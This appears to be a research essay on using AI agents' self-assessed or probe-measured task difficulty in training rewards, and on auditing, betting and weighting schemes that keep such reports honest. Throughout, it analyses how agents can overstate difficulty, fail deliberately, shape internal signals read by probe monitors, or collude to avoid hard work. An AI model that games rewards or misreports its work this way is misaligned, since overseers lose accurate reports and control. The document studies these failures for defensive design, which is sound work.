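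*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about how difficult a model finds a problem. It uses a probe throughout training to predict the model's expected reward. The probe takes activations from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, along with measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. In preliminary tests on four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, the probe was often more accurate than a separate predictor as large as the model.

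Choi and colleagues then trained two models with this method, called POISE, on problems from six areas, including mathematics, code and science. They updated the probe at every step, using results from recent attempts. Its predictions remained stable throughout training, so a probe can keep up with a changing model if the trainer keeps updating it with new results. Both models outperformed those trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that samples more attempts per problem.

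A probe that the trainer stops updating is less safe. According to *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026), any learned predictor of difficulty needs to stay calibrated as the model changes. Lee and colleagues found that the underlying signal can differ greatly even between related models. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens, responded more strongly to easy problems. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a related model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, the same four heads responded more strongly to hard problems. A probe that relied on those heads in the first model could be badly wrong about the second.

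### Whether the model can change the signal

Lee and colleagues also showed that a probe's reading can change while the problem stays the same. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they cut the output of the four heads associated with easy problems to a tenth of its normal level and doubled the output of four associated with hard ones. For problems people had rated 3 for difficulty, the average reading rose from 2.7 to 3.8. The opposite change lowered it to 1.6.

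A stricter test, with new probes and unseen problems, gave mixed results. In a Llama model, the intervention meant to make problems look easier lowered the difficulty reading by 0.27, while changing random heads had almost no effect. In the Qwen model, changing random heads lowered the reading more than changing the selected ones, so it is uncertain whether the selected heads carry the signal. The researchers also chose the changes themselves, and reinforcement learning would make similar changes only if something in the update pushed the model towards them.

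Whether the update favours them depends largely on when the trainer reads the signal. The argument below is derived from the standard policy update, not from experiments.

If the trainer reads the probe at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, every attempt at prompt $x$ has the same difficulty reading, $\delta(x)$. The adjusted reward is then $s-(1-\delta(x))$, and the subtracted term doesn't affect the expected update because it is a baseline that depends only on the prompt. An attempt therefore can't gain an advantage over another by making the prompt seem harder.

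Now suppose the trainer reads the probe during or after the answer $y$. The reading becomes $\delta(x,y)$ and differs between attempts, and the expected update is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s]+\sum_y \delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The second term makes answers with higher readings more likely, just as a benchmark based on stated difficulty favours answers that state a higher difficulty. If one of several successful attempts begins with a list of everything that could go wrong and gets a higher reading, training reinforces that opening, even though it didn't affect the result.

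The same thing can happen before an answer begins if the model wrote part of the prompt. An agent on a long job may summarise its progress and continue from the summary. A pessimistic summary might raise the difficulty reading at the start of the next stage. If the trainer then applies the adjusted reward to the whole job, including the summary, training favours pessimistic summaries. Only a reading from the original task description avoids this problem, because the model didn't write that text.

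POISE uses information from the answer without creating this incentive. It samples two independent attempts at each prompt and takes the benchmark for each attempt from the other's activations:

$$A_1=s_1-g(\phi_2),\qquad A_2=s_2-g(\phi_1).$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the results of the two attempts, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are their internal signals, $g$ is the probe's prediction of success, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the advantages. An attempt can't improve its own advantage by changing its activations, because those activations affect only the other attempt's benchmark. But the method needs two attempts at the same task, so it can't be used for tasks that can't be repeated.

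These protections depend on the trainer treating the reading as a fixed number. If the trainer includes the probe in the training loss and backpropagates through it, the update can change the activations directly. Choosing between models can also bring back pressure on the reading, because a trainer who trains several copies and keeps the one with the highest adjusted reward will favour copies with higher readings, even if no individual update did.

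### What an early reading gives up

Reading the signal at the end of the prompt removes the pressure, but the benchmark then only reduces noise, which was the purpose of POISE. To stop an agent from avoiding hard work, the benchmark must affect the agent's choice between tasks.

A trainer could estimate difficulty by applying a probe to the model's internal states as it processes each task description separately, before the agent chooses a task. The agent can't alter these estimates, because it didn't write the descriptions. But training would then favour tasks whose difficulty the probe overestimates, just as training with the model's own ratings would favour tasks whose difficulty the model overestimates.

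A weak probe also corrects too little, because fitting it by squared error pulls its predictions towards the average. In the two-task example, it might predict a difficulty of 0.25 for the easy task and 0.45 for the hard one, when the true difficulties are 0.1 and 0.6. The adjusted reward then averages +0.15 on the easy task and −0.15 on the hard one. The gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.3, but the agent still gets more reward by avoiding the hard task.

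An early reading also misses whatever the model would learn by doing the work. In long agent tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence predicted failure only weakly at first and much better near the end, though an internal signal might behave differently. Readings taken after an answer can be quite accurate. In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded activations at the last token of finished answers and trained a small network to predict whether the answers were right. The network's AUROC on unseen questions peaked at about 0.9. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning, the linear probe in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reached an AUROC of only 0.64 before the model answered.

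The two studies used different models and questions, and a finished answer may show that an attempt failed without showing that the task was hard. Still, the trainer seems to face a trade-off, because the reading that the model can least influence is taken before the model has discovered that a file is missing or a proof doesn't work.

### Rewarding a model's internal confidence

Several experiments have tied a reward directly to an internal signal, though their purpose was to improve reasoning without an answer key. They reward a model for being confident, as measured by its output probabilities. One common measure, self-certainty, is

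$$C(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr).$$

At each position $t$ in an answer of $|y|$ tokens, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The term inside the sum measures how far those probabilities are from $U$, an even spread over all tokens. With only two possible tokens, the term is 0 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, about 0.51 for 0.9 and 0.1, and about 1.61 for 0.99 and 0.01. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right.

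In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems with self-certainty and two similar measures as the reward. Accuracy generally improved for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Some runs collapsed, with answers suddenly becoming much shorter. But Qwen2.5-Math kept improving throughout.

Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, and reasoning improved only slightly. As training continued, words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in an argument, became less frequent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this change helps explain the later decline. Models that already had extra training to follow instructions gained little, even early on.

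In a more extreme case, described in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-1.7B only for self-certainty. Between steps 30 and 80, its average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on validation problems fell from 73.43 percent to zero. A Llama model's accuracy also fell to zero. One trained model repeatedly checked its list of the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had calculated 284/2 = 142 earlier in the same answer. Its self-certainty on that problem was higher than at the model's most accurate stage. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes the risk as an overconfident model reinforcing its own errors.

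Lu and colleagues reduced the decline by making the reward harder to earn. Their method sorts the self-certainty scores of each answer's tokens from most to least certain, divides them into ten groups, and averages each group. An answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight groups. It earns the reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible answers to the same question. The method also excludes short answers and skips questions where all the eligible answers would earn the same reward.

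In one comparison, accuracy with this method peaked at 73.4 percent and ended at 72.7. With average self-certainty as the reward, it fell from 69.7 to 62.7. When the two most certain answers in each group were rewarded, accuracy reached 75.89 percent and then collapsed to 6.14. A more demanding signal can therefore delay or limit the drop in accuracy, at least in models of up to 3 billion parameters, the largest tested. But the reward still doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so the experiments don't show that the improvement would survive longer training.

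These rewards encourage the model to make questions look easy, whereas a difficulty adjustment with a lenient benchmark encourages it to make tasks look hard. They also include no reward for correct answers, so the model can become more confident while its answers get worse. A difficulty adjustment would normally keep that reward, and its effects might be milder. Still, the experiments show that an internal signal can stop tracking success once training rewards it, even though the model never writes the signal down.

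### Drift, selection and deliberate shaping

Training changes the model, which can make a probe inaccurate whether or not the reward uses it. There is no particular reason to expect this drift to raise the probe's readings, and a trainer can often correct it by refitting the probe to recent results.

When readings differ between attempts and affect the reward, training reinforces the attempts whose readings raise the reward most. This selection moves the readings in a predictable direction, even if the model has no information about the probe. The rise in self-certainty is an example, though self-certainty is measured from output probabilities rather than by a probe. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that models penalised through a probe learned to shift the internal representation that the probe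 reads.

Deliberate shaping, unlike selection, would require the model to know or guess how the trainer measures difficulty and then act to change the reading, perhaps by dwelling on ways the task could fail. None of the experiments on internal confidence tested for this, and selection is enough to explain their results.

The two-copy comparison that can expose misstatement also separates drift from the other two causes. Both copies will drift, so if readings rise further above measured difficulty in the copy whose reward depends on them, the reward caused the difference. To test for deliberate shaping, the trainer could tell a copy about the probe and how its readings will affect reward, then check whether the readings change before any reinforcement learning.

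Refitting the probe works less well against selection than against drift. Refitting on new results can correct readings that are generally too high, but selection starts again on the new probe as soon as the reward depends on it. If training has made easy and hard tasks look alike in the activations the probe uses, the refitted probe can't tell them apart either. Refitting also doesn't guard against deliberate failure, which would raise both the measured difficulty and the probe's readings.

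## Checking self-assessed difficulty against outside evidence

A trainer who wants to reward easy and hard tasks equally needs information that the model's own difficulty report doesn't supply. Repeated attempts, other judges and occasional audits can provide it, though each requires extra resources. The trainer can also give the report less influence on the reward, or none.

### Repeated attempts

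The most direct check is to run the model on the same task several times and compare its pass rate with the difficulty it stated. With $n$ independent attempts at a task the model solves with probability $p$, the pass rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model solves a task half the time, its success rate measured over 16 attempts has a standard error of 0.125. If the model rated the task's difficulty, meaning its expected failure rate, at 0.6, the overstatement of 0.1 would be smaller than that standard error. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 would take 400 attempts.

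Checking many tasks together takes fewer runs than testing each one separately. A trainer can collect 400 different tasks that the model rated 0.6, run each one once, and see whether about 40 percent succeed. This is about as precise as 400 attempts at one task, and it works for tasks that can't be repeated. But a model could pass this check by rating equal numbers of tasks with difficulties of 0.3 and 0.9 as 0.6. It would gain nothing overall, because each overrated task needs an underrated one to balance it, but its ratings would no longer distinguish the easy tasks from the hard ones.

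The larger weakness is that the pass rate comes from the model under assessment. The model can fail deliberately more easily than it can fake success, so a low pass rate doesn't confirm that a task is difficult, though a high one can refute the claim. Suppose the model rates a task's difficulty at 0.6, implying a 40% pass rate, and then succeeds in 12 of 16 attempts. If the rating were right, a result at least that good would occur in about 1 of every 200 sets of 16 attempts. Six successes would fit the rating, but also an easy task that the model attempted with little effort.

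The incentive to succeed can even disappear if a single long episode contains all the attempts. Suppose each attempt's reward is its result minus the average result of the others. A deliberate failure then lowers that attempt's reward by one point and raises the other attempts' rewards by one point in total. The episode's rewards therefore add up to zero however many attempts succeed.

A trainer can avoid this by measuring the pass rate of an earlier copy of the model, saved before difficulty affected the reward. SelfBudgeter similarly used the original model's answers to cap token budgets. Training never rewarded the earlier copy for failing, but its pass rates become less relevant as the current model improves.

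### Using a second opinion to make honesty pay

Another model can rate a task by reading it, which takes far less compute than making 16 attempts. Human ratings are also available for many tasks, although people and models find different things hard. The trainer could replace the model's report with one of these ratings, or use the rating to check the report, as SWEAR does with its difficulty scores.

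Economists have shown that even a rough second opinion can be enough to give an agent an incentive to report honestly. The classic result is in Crémer and McLean's *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988). Laffont and Martimort explain the idea in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (1998). If two agents' private information is correlated, the principal can make one agent's payment depend on what the other reports. The payment works like a bet on which an honest agent breaks even and a dishonest one loses.

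In the two-task example, suppose a judge calls each task easy or hard and is right 80 percent of the time. The trainer subtracts 0.9 from the model's result if it reports that the task is easy and 0.4 if it reports that the task is hard, so the model gains 0.5 by calling an easy task hard. To offset this, the trainer attaches a bet to every report of "hard", which adds 0.17 to the model's reward if the judge agrees and subtracts 0.67 if the judge disagrees. The bet averages zero on a hard task and −0.5 on an easy one, which cancels the gain from lying. With a slightly larger bet, lying would lower the model's average reward.

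Honest reports now average 0 on both tasks, while success still earns a full point more than failure. No reward based only on the model's own report and result could achieve this. However, the bet has to grow as the judge becomes less accurate:

| Judge's accuracy | Gain if the judge agrees | Loss if the judge disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 51% | 12.25 | 12.75 |

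If the judge were barely better than chance, the bets would add far more noise to training than a result worth 0 or 1 could overcome.

The judge's answers must also be detailed enough. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) describes the general condition, called convex independence, under which no kind of agent's expectations about the outside signal can be a weighted average of the other kinds' expectations. Suppose there are also medium tasks, which the judge calls hard half the time. That is the average of the 20 percent rate for easy tasks and the 80 percent rate for hard ones, so suitable bets are no longer guaranteed to exist if the judge can say only "easy" or "hard". The condition typically holds if the judge has at least as many possible answers as there are kinds of task.

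Economists have long regarded the result as too good to be true. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) reports that critics attribute it to three assumptions: agents care only about their average payment, the designer knows exactly how the agents' information is related, and the agents know this too. Lopomo and colleagues add that the scheme can fail if agents have limited budgets, can't be made to pay large penalties, face competing offers or collude. They also prove that it can still work if there is a little uncertainty about what agents believe, but not if there is a lot.

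Some of these objections matter less for a model in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, and a trainer can estimate how often the judge agrees with measured pass rates. But this estimate goes out of date as the model changes. A trainer who limits rewards to a fixed range also can't use very large bets.

### Shared errors, collusion and missing knowledge

A second language model may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, versus 33 percent for random guessing. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, versus 13 percent for random guessing.

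Models from the same company agreed more often in both sets. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies. A trainer can't always tell from a model's origin whether it would judge independently. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

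The study covered answers rather than difficulty ratings, so it makes shared mistakes in difficulty ratings likely but doesn't demonstrate them. If two models both overrate the difficulty of long routine calculations, each will confirm the other's rating. The bets described above reward a model for reporting what it believes, but they don't correct a mistaken belief that the judge shares.

Collusion is a separate problem. Laffont and Martimort point out that agents who keep no surplus under such a scheme have a reason to collude against it. In their model, two agents report how much they value a public project. If they can collude and their information is only weakly correlated, the principal can no longer use large rewards and penalties to get honest reports while leaving the agents no surplus.

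Suppose two copies of a model check each other under the bets above, and both call every task hard. On an easy task, each averages 0.5 from the lenient benchmark and 0.17 from the bet. Training that updates both copies from the same rewards could reinforce this false report in each, even if they never communicate. This is a prediction from the incentives, not an experimental result. A trainer could prevent this collusion by freezing the judge or by not rewarding it for agreement.

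Even an honest and independent judge may not know what made the agent's report useful. Suppose a task looks easy but is hard because a file the agent needs is missing. The agent knows this, but the judge still calls such tasks easy 80 percent of the time. If the agent honestly reports "hard", it breaks even on the result and loses an average of 0.5 on the bet. If it reports "easy", it loses 0.5 because of the strict benchmark. The agent therefore gains nothing by revealing that the file is missing, and with a larger bet, it would do better to hide this.

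### Audits

A trainer can keep using the model's own difficulty reports, which take little effort to collect, and run a more laborious check on a random sample of tasks. If overstating difficulty raises the reward by 0.5, honest reporting earns more on average only when the audit probability times the penalty exceeds 0.5. Auditing one report in ten requires a penalty above 5, and auditing one in a hundred requires a penalty above 50.

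This assumes that an audit always identifies a false report, but a pass rate can't always do so. Suppose an audit consists of 16 attempts, and the trainer penalises the model if its pass rate is at least 0.25 above the probability of success it stated. The trainer would penalise an honest report on a task with a success rate of 0.5 in 3.8 percent of audits. A model that rated the easy task's difficulty at 0.2 instead of 0.1 would never be caught, because even 16 successes would put its pass rate only 0.2 above its stated probability of 0.8.

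Rare audits also give the model little to learn from. If the trainer audits one report in a thousand, there is a 37 percent chance that a thousand false reports will produce no penalty. Until the model receives a penalty, training reinforces its exaggeration of difficulty.

### The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines random audits with a proper scoring rule. In the paper's setting, several agents each offer a contribution, such as a set of documents, and state their confidence that it is relevant. A coordinator uses only the contributions with the highest stated confidence. Agents benefit from being chosen, so they gain by overstating confidence, which corresponds to understating difficulty.

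A scoring rule alone provably can't stop agents from overstating their confidence to be chosen. If being chosen is worth $b$ and the Brier score has weight $w$, an agent gains by overstating its confidence by $d$ to reach the cutoff whenever $b>wd^2$. With $w=1$ and $b=0.04$, every agent whose true confidence is less than 0.2 below the cutoff gains by exaggerating.

Their solution, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM), gives each agent a payment of

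$$T=-G-P+\frac{z}{\varepsilon}\Bigl[xs+w\bigl(1-(q-s)^2\bigr)\Bigr].$$

- $G$ is the benefit the agent gets from being chosen. Subtracting it removes the direct reason to exaggerate.
- $P$ is a charge for the value that other agents' contributions would have provided if this agent had not taken part, according to their own reports.
- $\varepsilon$ is the probability of an audit, and $z$ is 1 if an audit takes place and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ keeps the average payment the same however rare audits are.
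- $x$ is the value of the agent's position, or 0 if the coordinator didn't choose it. $s$ is 1 if the audit finds the contribution relevant and 0 if not, and $q$ is the stated confidence.

Suppose one place has a value of 1. An agent believes its contribution has a 0.6 chance of being relevant, and a rival has stated 0.7. If the agent claims 0.8, it takes the place and is charged 0.7, but it receives an average credit of 0.6 for relevance. It therefore loses 0.1 on average and, with $w=1$, another 0.04 through the Brier score. Zhou and colleagues prove that honest reporting is the single best choice, whatever the other agents report.

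The researchers tested the incentives on 200 web-search queries, with six agents competing for two places. The agents used two Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers first recorded each agent's confidence, then asked for it again under different reward rules. In some tests, they also gave the agent a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report.

| Reward rule | Payoffs listed? | Average change from earlier confidence | Share of lower-ranked agents that crossed the cutoff |
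|---|---|---|---|
| None, simply asked again | No | 0.185 | 0% |
| Benefit from being chosen | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Benefit plus Brier score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Benefit plus Brier score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Brier score with the benefit cancelled | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| APSM | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

When agents benefited from being chosen, their average stated confidence was 0.218 higher than when they were simply asked again. Under the uncompensated Brier score, they exaggerated more when they could see the payoffs. Cancelling the benefit almost eliminated the distortion. A rule that only cancelled the benefit was simpler than APSM and reproduced the original choice of agents more often, in 92.5 percent of cases compared with 85.5 percent.

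APSM's advantage appeared when payoffs were calculated imperfectly. In a simulation with small random errors in the payoffs, 11.2 percent of reports changed which agents the coordinator chose under APSM, compared with 18.6 percent under the simpler rule. However, if the designers' estimate of the benefit from being chosen was off by 5 percent, APSM reproduced the original choice in only 46.5 percent of cases.

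Less frequent audits save money but make payments more erratic. In the search task, the variance of the payments was 15.4 times as high with an audit probability of 0.1 as with full auditing. In a second task, diagnosing database faults, it was 30.1 times as high.

These experiments used prompts and payoff tables, so they don't show whether training would lead to honest reports. The proof also assumes that agents don't collude, that they care only about the current round, and that their contributions are fixed before they report. The last assumption rules out deliberate failure, because the agent has already done its work by the time it reports.

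APSM also can't make hard tasks as rewarding as easy ones. If $G$ were the extra reward from a lenient benchmark, the mechanism would subtract it, which would remove the difficulty adjustment. The remaining reward is higher on average for contributions that are more likely to succeed. The mechanism is better suited to getting honest reports for assigning work than to correcting the reward for that work.

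### Inspecting only some results

Audits can be more likely for some tasks than for others. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who pays an AI provider but can't see which model the provider used. The user first gets a cheap, rough signal of quality, then decides whether to pay for a detailed inspection. The contract states in advance which signals lead to an inspection and what the provider earns in each case.

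In one case study based on question-answering data, the cheap signal was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the detailed inspection compared the answer with one from GPT-4. Under the best contract, the user inspected only short answers, paying \$0.47 for those that compared well, and paid \$0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. This left the user 14 percent better off than the best contract that didn't allow choosing which answers to inspect.

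In a second study on software repairs, the initial signal was the result of two tests, and the inspection ran eight more. When tests required few resources, the best policy was to inspect programs that passed both initial tests. As tests required more resources, the best policy became inspecting programs that failed both, and then inspecting none.

Saig and colleagues also found that when inspections are random and the user can promise unlimited payments, there is no best contract, because the user can always save money by inspecting less often and paying more after each inspection. As the cost of inspection approaches zero, the promised payments grow without limit. A best contract does exist if an inspection can only reduce the provider's pay, or if the user can't commit to a probability of inspection in advance.

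These contracts check the quality of work, but a trainer could apply the same approach to difficulty reports. The trainer could compare each report with an estimate from another model that takes little compute, and use 16 attempts to audit only reports well above that estimate. If a tenth of reports were that high and the trainer audited half of them, the 16-attempt audit would cover 5 percent of tasks. But a model could learn to exaggerate by just less than the amount that triggers an audit. It would also face more audits when its reports reflected information the estimate lacked, though an accurate audit would then confirm them. In APSM, by contrast, an agent's report doesn't affect its chance of an audit.

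### Giving the report less weight

When a trainer can't verify a report, another option is to let it affect the reward less. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) explain why this can make decisions more accurate. In their model, a designer wants to match a decision to a true quantity, such as a website's quality, but sees only data that the website's owner can manipulate.

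Applied to difficulty, let $d$ be the true difficulty and $\gamma$ the tendency to exaggerate, which varies between cases. If the trainer gives the report a weight of $\beta$, the model reports

$$r=d+m\beta\gamma,$$

where $m$ measures how easily reports can be manipulated. The more the report matters, the more it reflects the tendency to exaggerate instead of the difficulty. If every report contained the same exaggeration, the trainer could subtract it without losing any information. The loss occurs because the exaggeration varies and the trainer can't tell how much of a high report is due to it.

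In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, $m$ is 1, and $d$ and $\gamma$ are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Their formula for the average squared error is then $(1-\beta)^2+\beta^4$, provided the designer also corrects for average exaggeration.

| Weight on the report | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the report) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (the best weight) | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (refitted until it stops changing) | 0.317 |
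| 1 (trust the report fully) | 1.00 |

A designer who repeatedly collects new data and refits the rule ends up with a weight of 0.68. That weight makes the best use of the reports received, but those reports contain a lot of exaggeration. Lowering the weight slightly makes the reports more informative, and the designer still uses them almost as well.

The best weight still sacrifices some accuracy. Of the total error of 0.289, about 0.258 comes from the remaining exaggeration, and the other 0.031 comes from giving the reports less weight than their actual quality justifies. Once the reports have improved, a designer who refitted the rule would choose a weight of 0.74, and exaggeration would then increase. The gain therefore depends on committing to the lower weight, which a trainer who recalculates the weight after every round of training has not done.

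In the two-task example, a weight of 0.59 on honest reports would reduce the gap in average reward between easy and hard tasks from 0.5 to about 0.2. The agent would still earn more by avoiding hard tasks. Medicare's revised formula was a similar compromise.

The figure of 0.59 depends on the example's assumptions. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight approaches zero as manipulation becomes easier, and a model can very easily write a higher number. The best weight on stated difficulty may therefore be very small unless the trainer penalizes exaggeration, for instance with a scoring rule.

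### When honesty raises later standards

A model's difficulty report can affect its later rewards as well as the current one. An agent that performs well or admits that its work is easy faces a higher standard next time. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Weitzman described it in Soviet planning.

Suppose a trainer uses the model's report on one easy task to set the benchmark for the next ten tasks of the same kind. An honest report of 0.1 sets the benchmark at 0.9. If the model reports 0.6 instead, the benchmark drops to 0.4, and the model gains 0.5 on each later task, or 5 points in total. A Brier score on the original report would need a weight above 20 to outweigh that gain. Even with a weight of 20, the model would do best by overstating the difficulty by 0.25.

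As with deliberate failure, ordinary training reinforces this strategy only if it credits the early report with the later rewards.

A trainer can fix benchmarks for a set period, as the Soviet reform fixed targets, but they become too lenient as the model improves. Benchmarks based on other agents' results would also help, provided those agents aren't copies with the same incentive. The trainer can also give recent reports less weight. Frankel and Kartik describe a study by Bonatti and Cisternas of firms that set prices using a score of each consumer's past behaviour. Firms learned more about consumers when the score gave too little weight to recent purchases, because consumers then had less reason to manipulate those purchases.

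### Using the assessment outside the reward

The assessment may be more reliable if it doesn't affect the reward at all. In Frankel and Kartik's model, agents don't exaggerate a report that is given zero weight. A trainer could still use the assessment to decide which tasks a person should review, which agent should do a task or when to offer help.

But these decisions can also give the model an incentive to misreport difficulty. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the agents' only incentive to exaggerate was being chosen, and almost all the lower-ranked agents exaggerated. If an agent can exchange any task it calls hard for a new one, it gains by overstating the difficulty of tasks it would rather not do. It can then avoid hard work, which is the behavior the difficulty adjustment was meant to prevent.

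Monitoring can bias an agent's difficulty ratings in either direction. If people examine the tasks it calls hard more closely and catch shortcuts that would otherwise earn reward, the agent gains by calling tasks easy. If they give it more time or excuse its failures on those tasks, it gains by calling them hard.

An agent has the least stake in its report when nothing that happens to it depends on that report. For example, a trainer could use the assessments only to find kinds of task where the benchmark seems unfair, then measure those tasks independently and base any new benchmark on the measurements.
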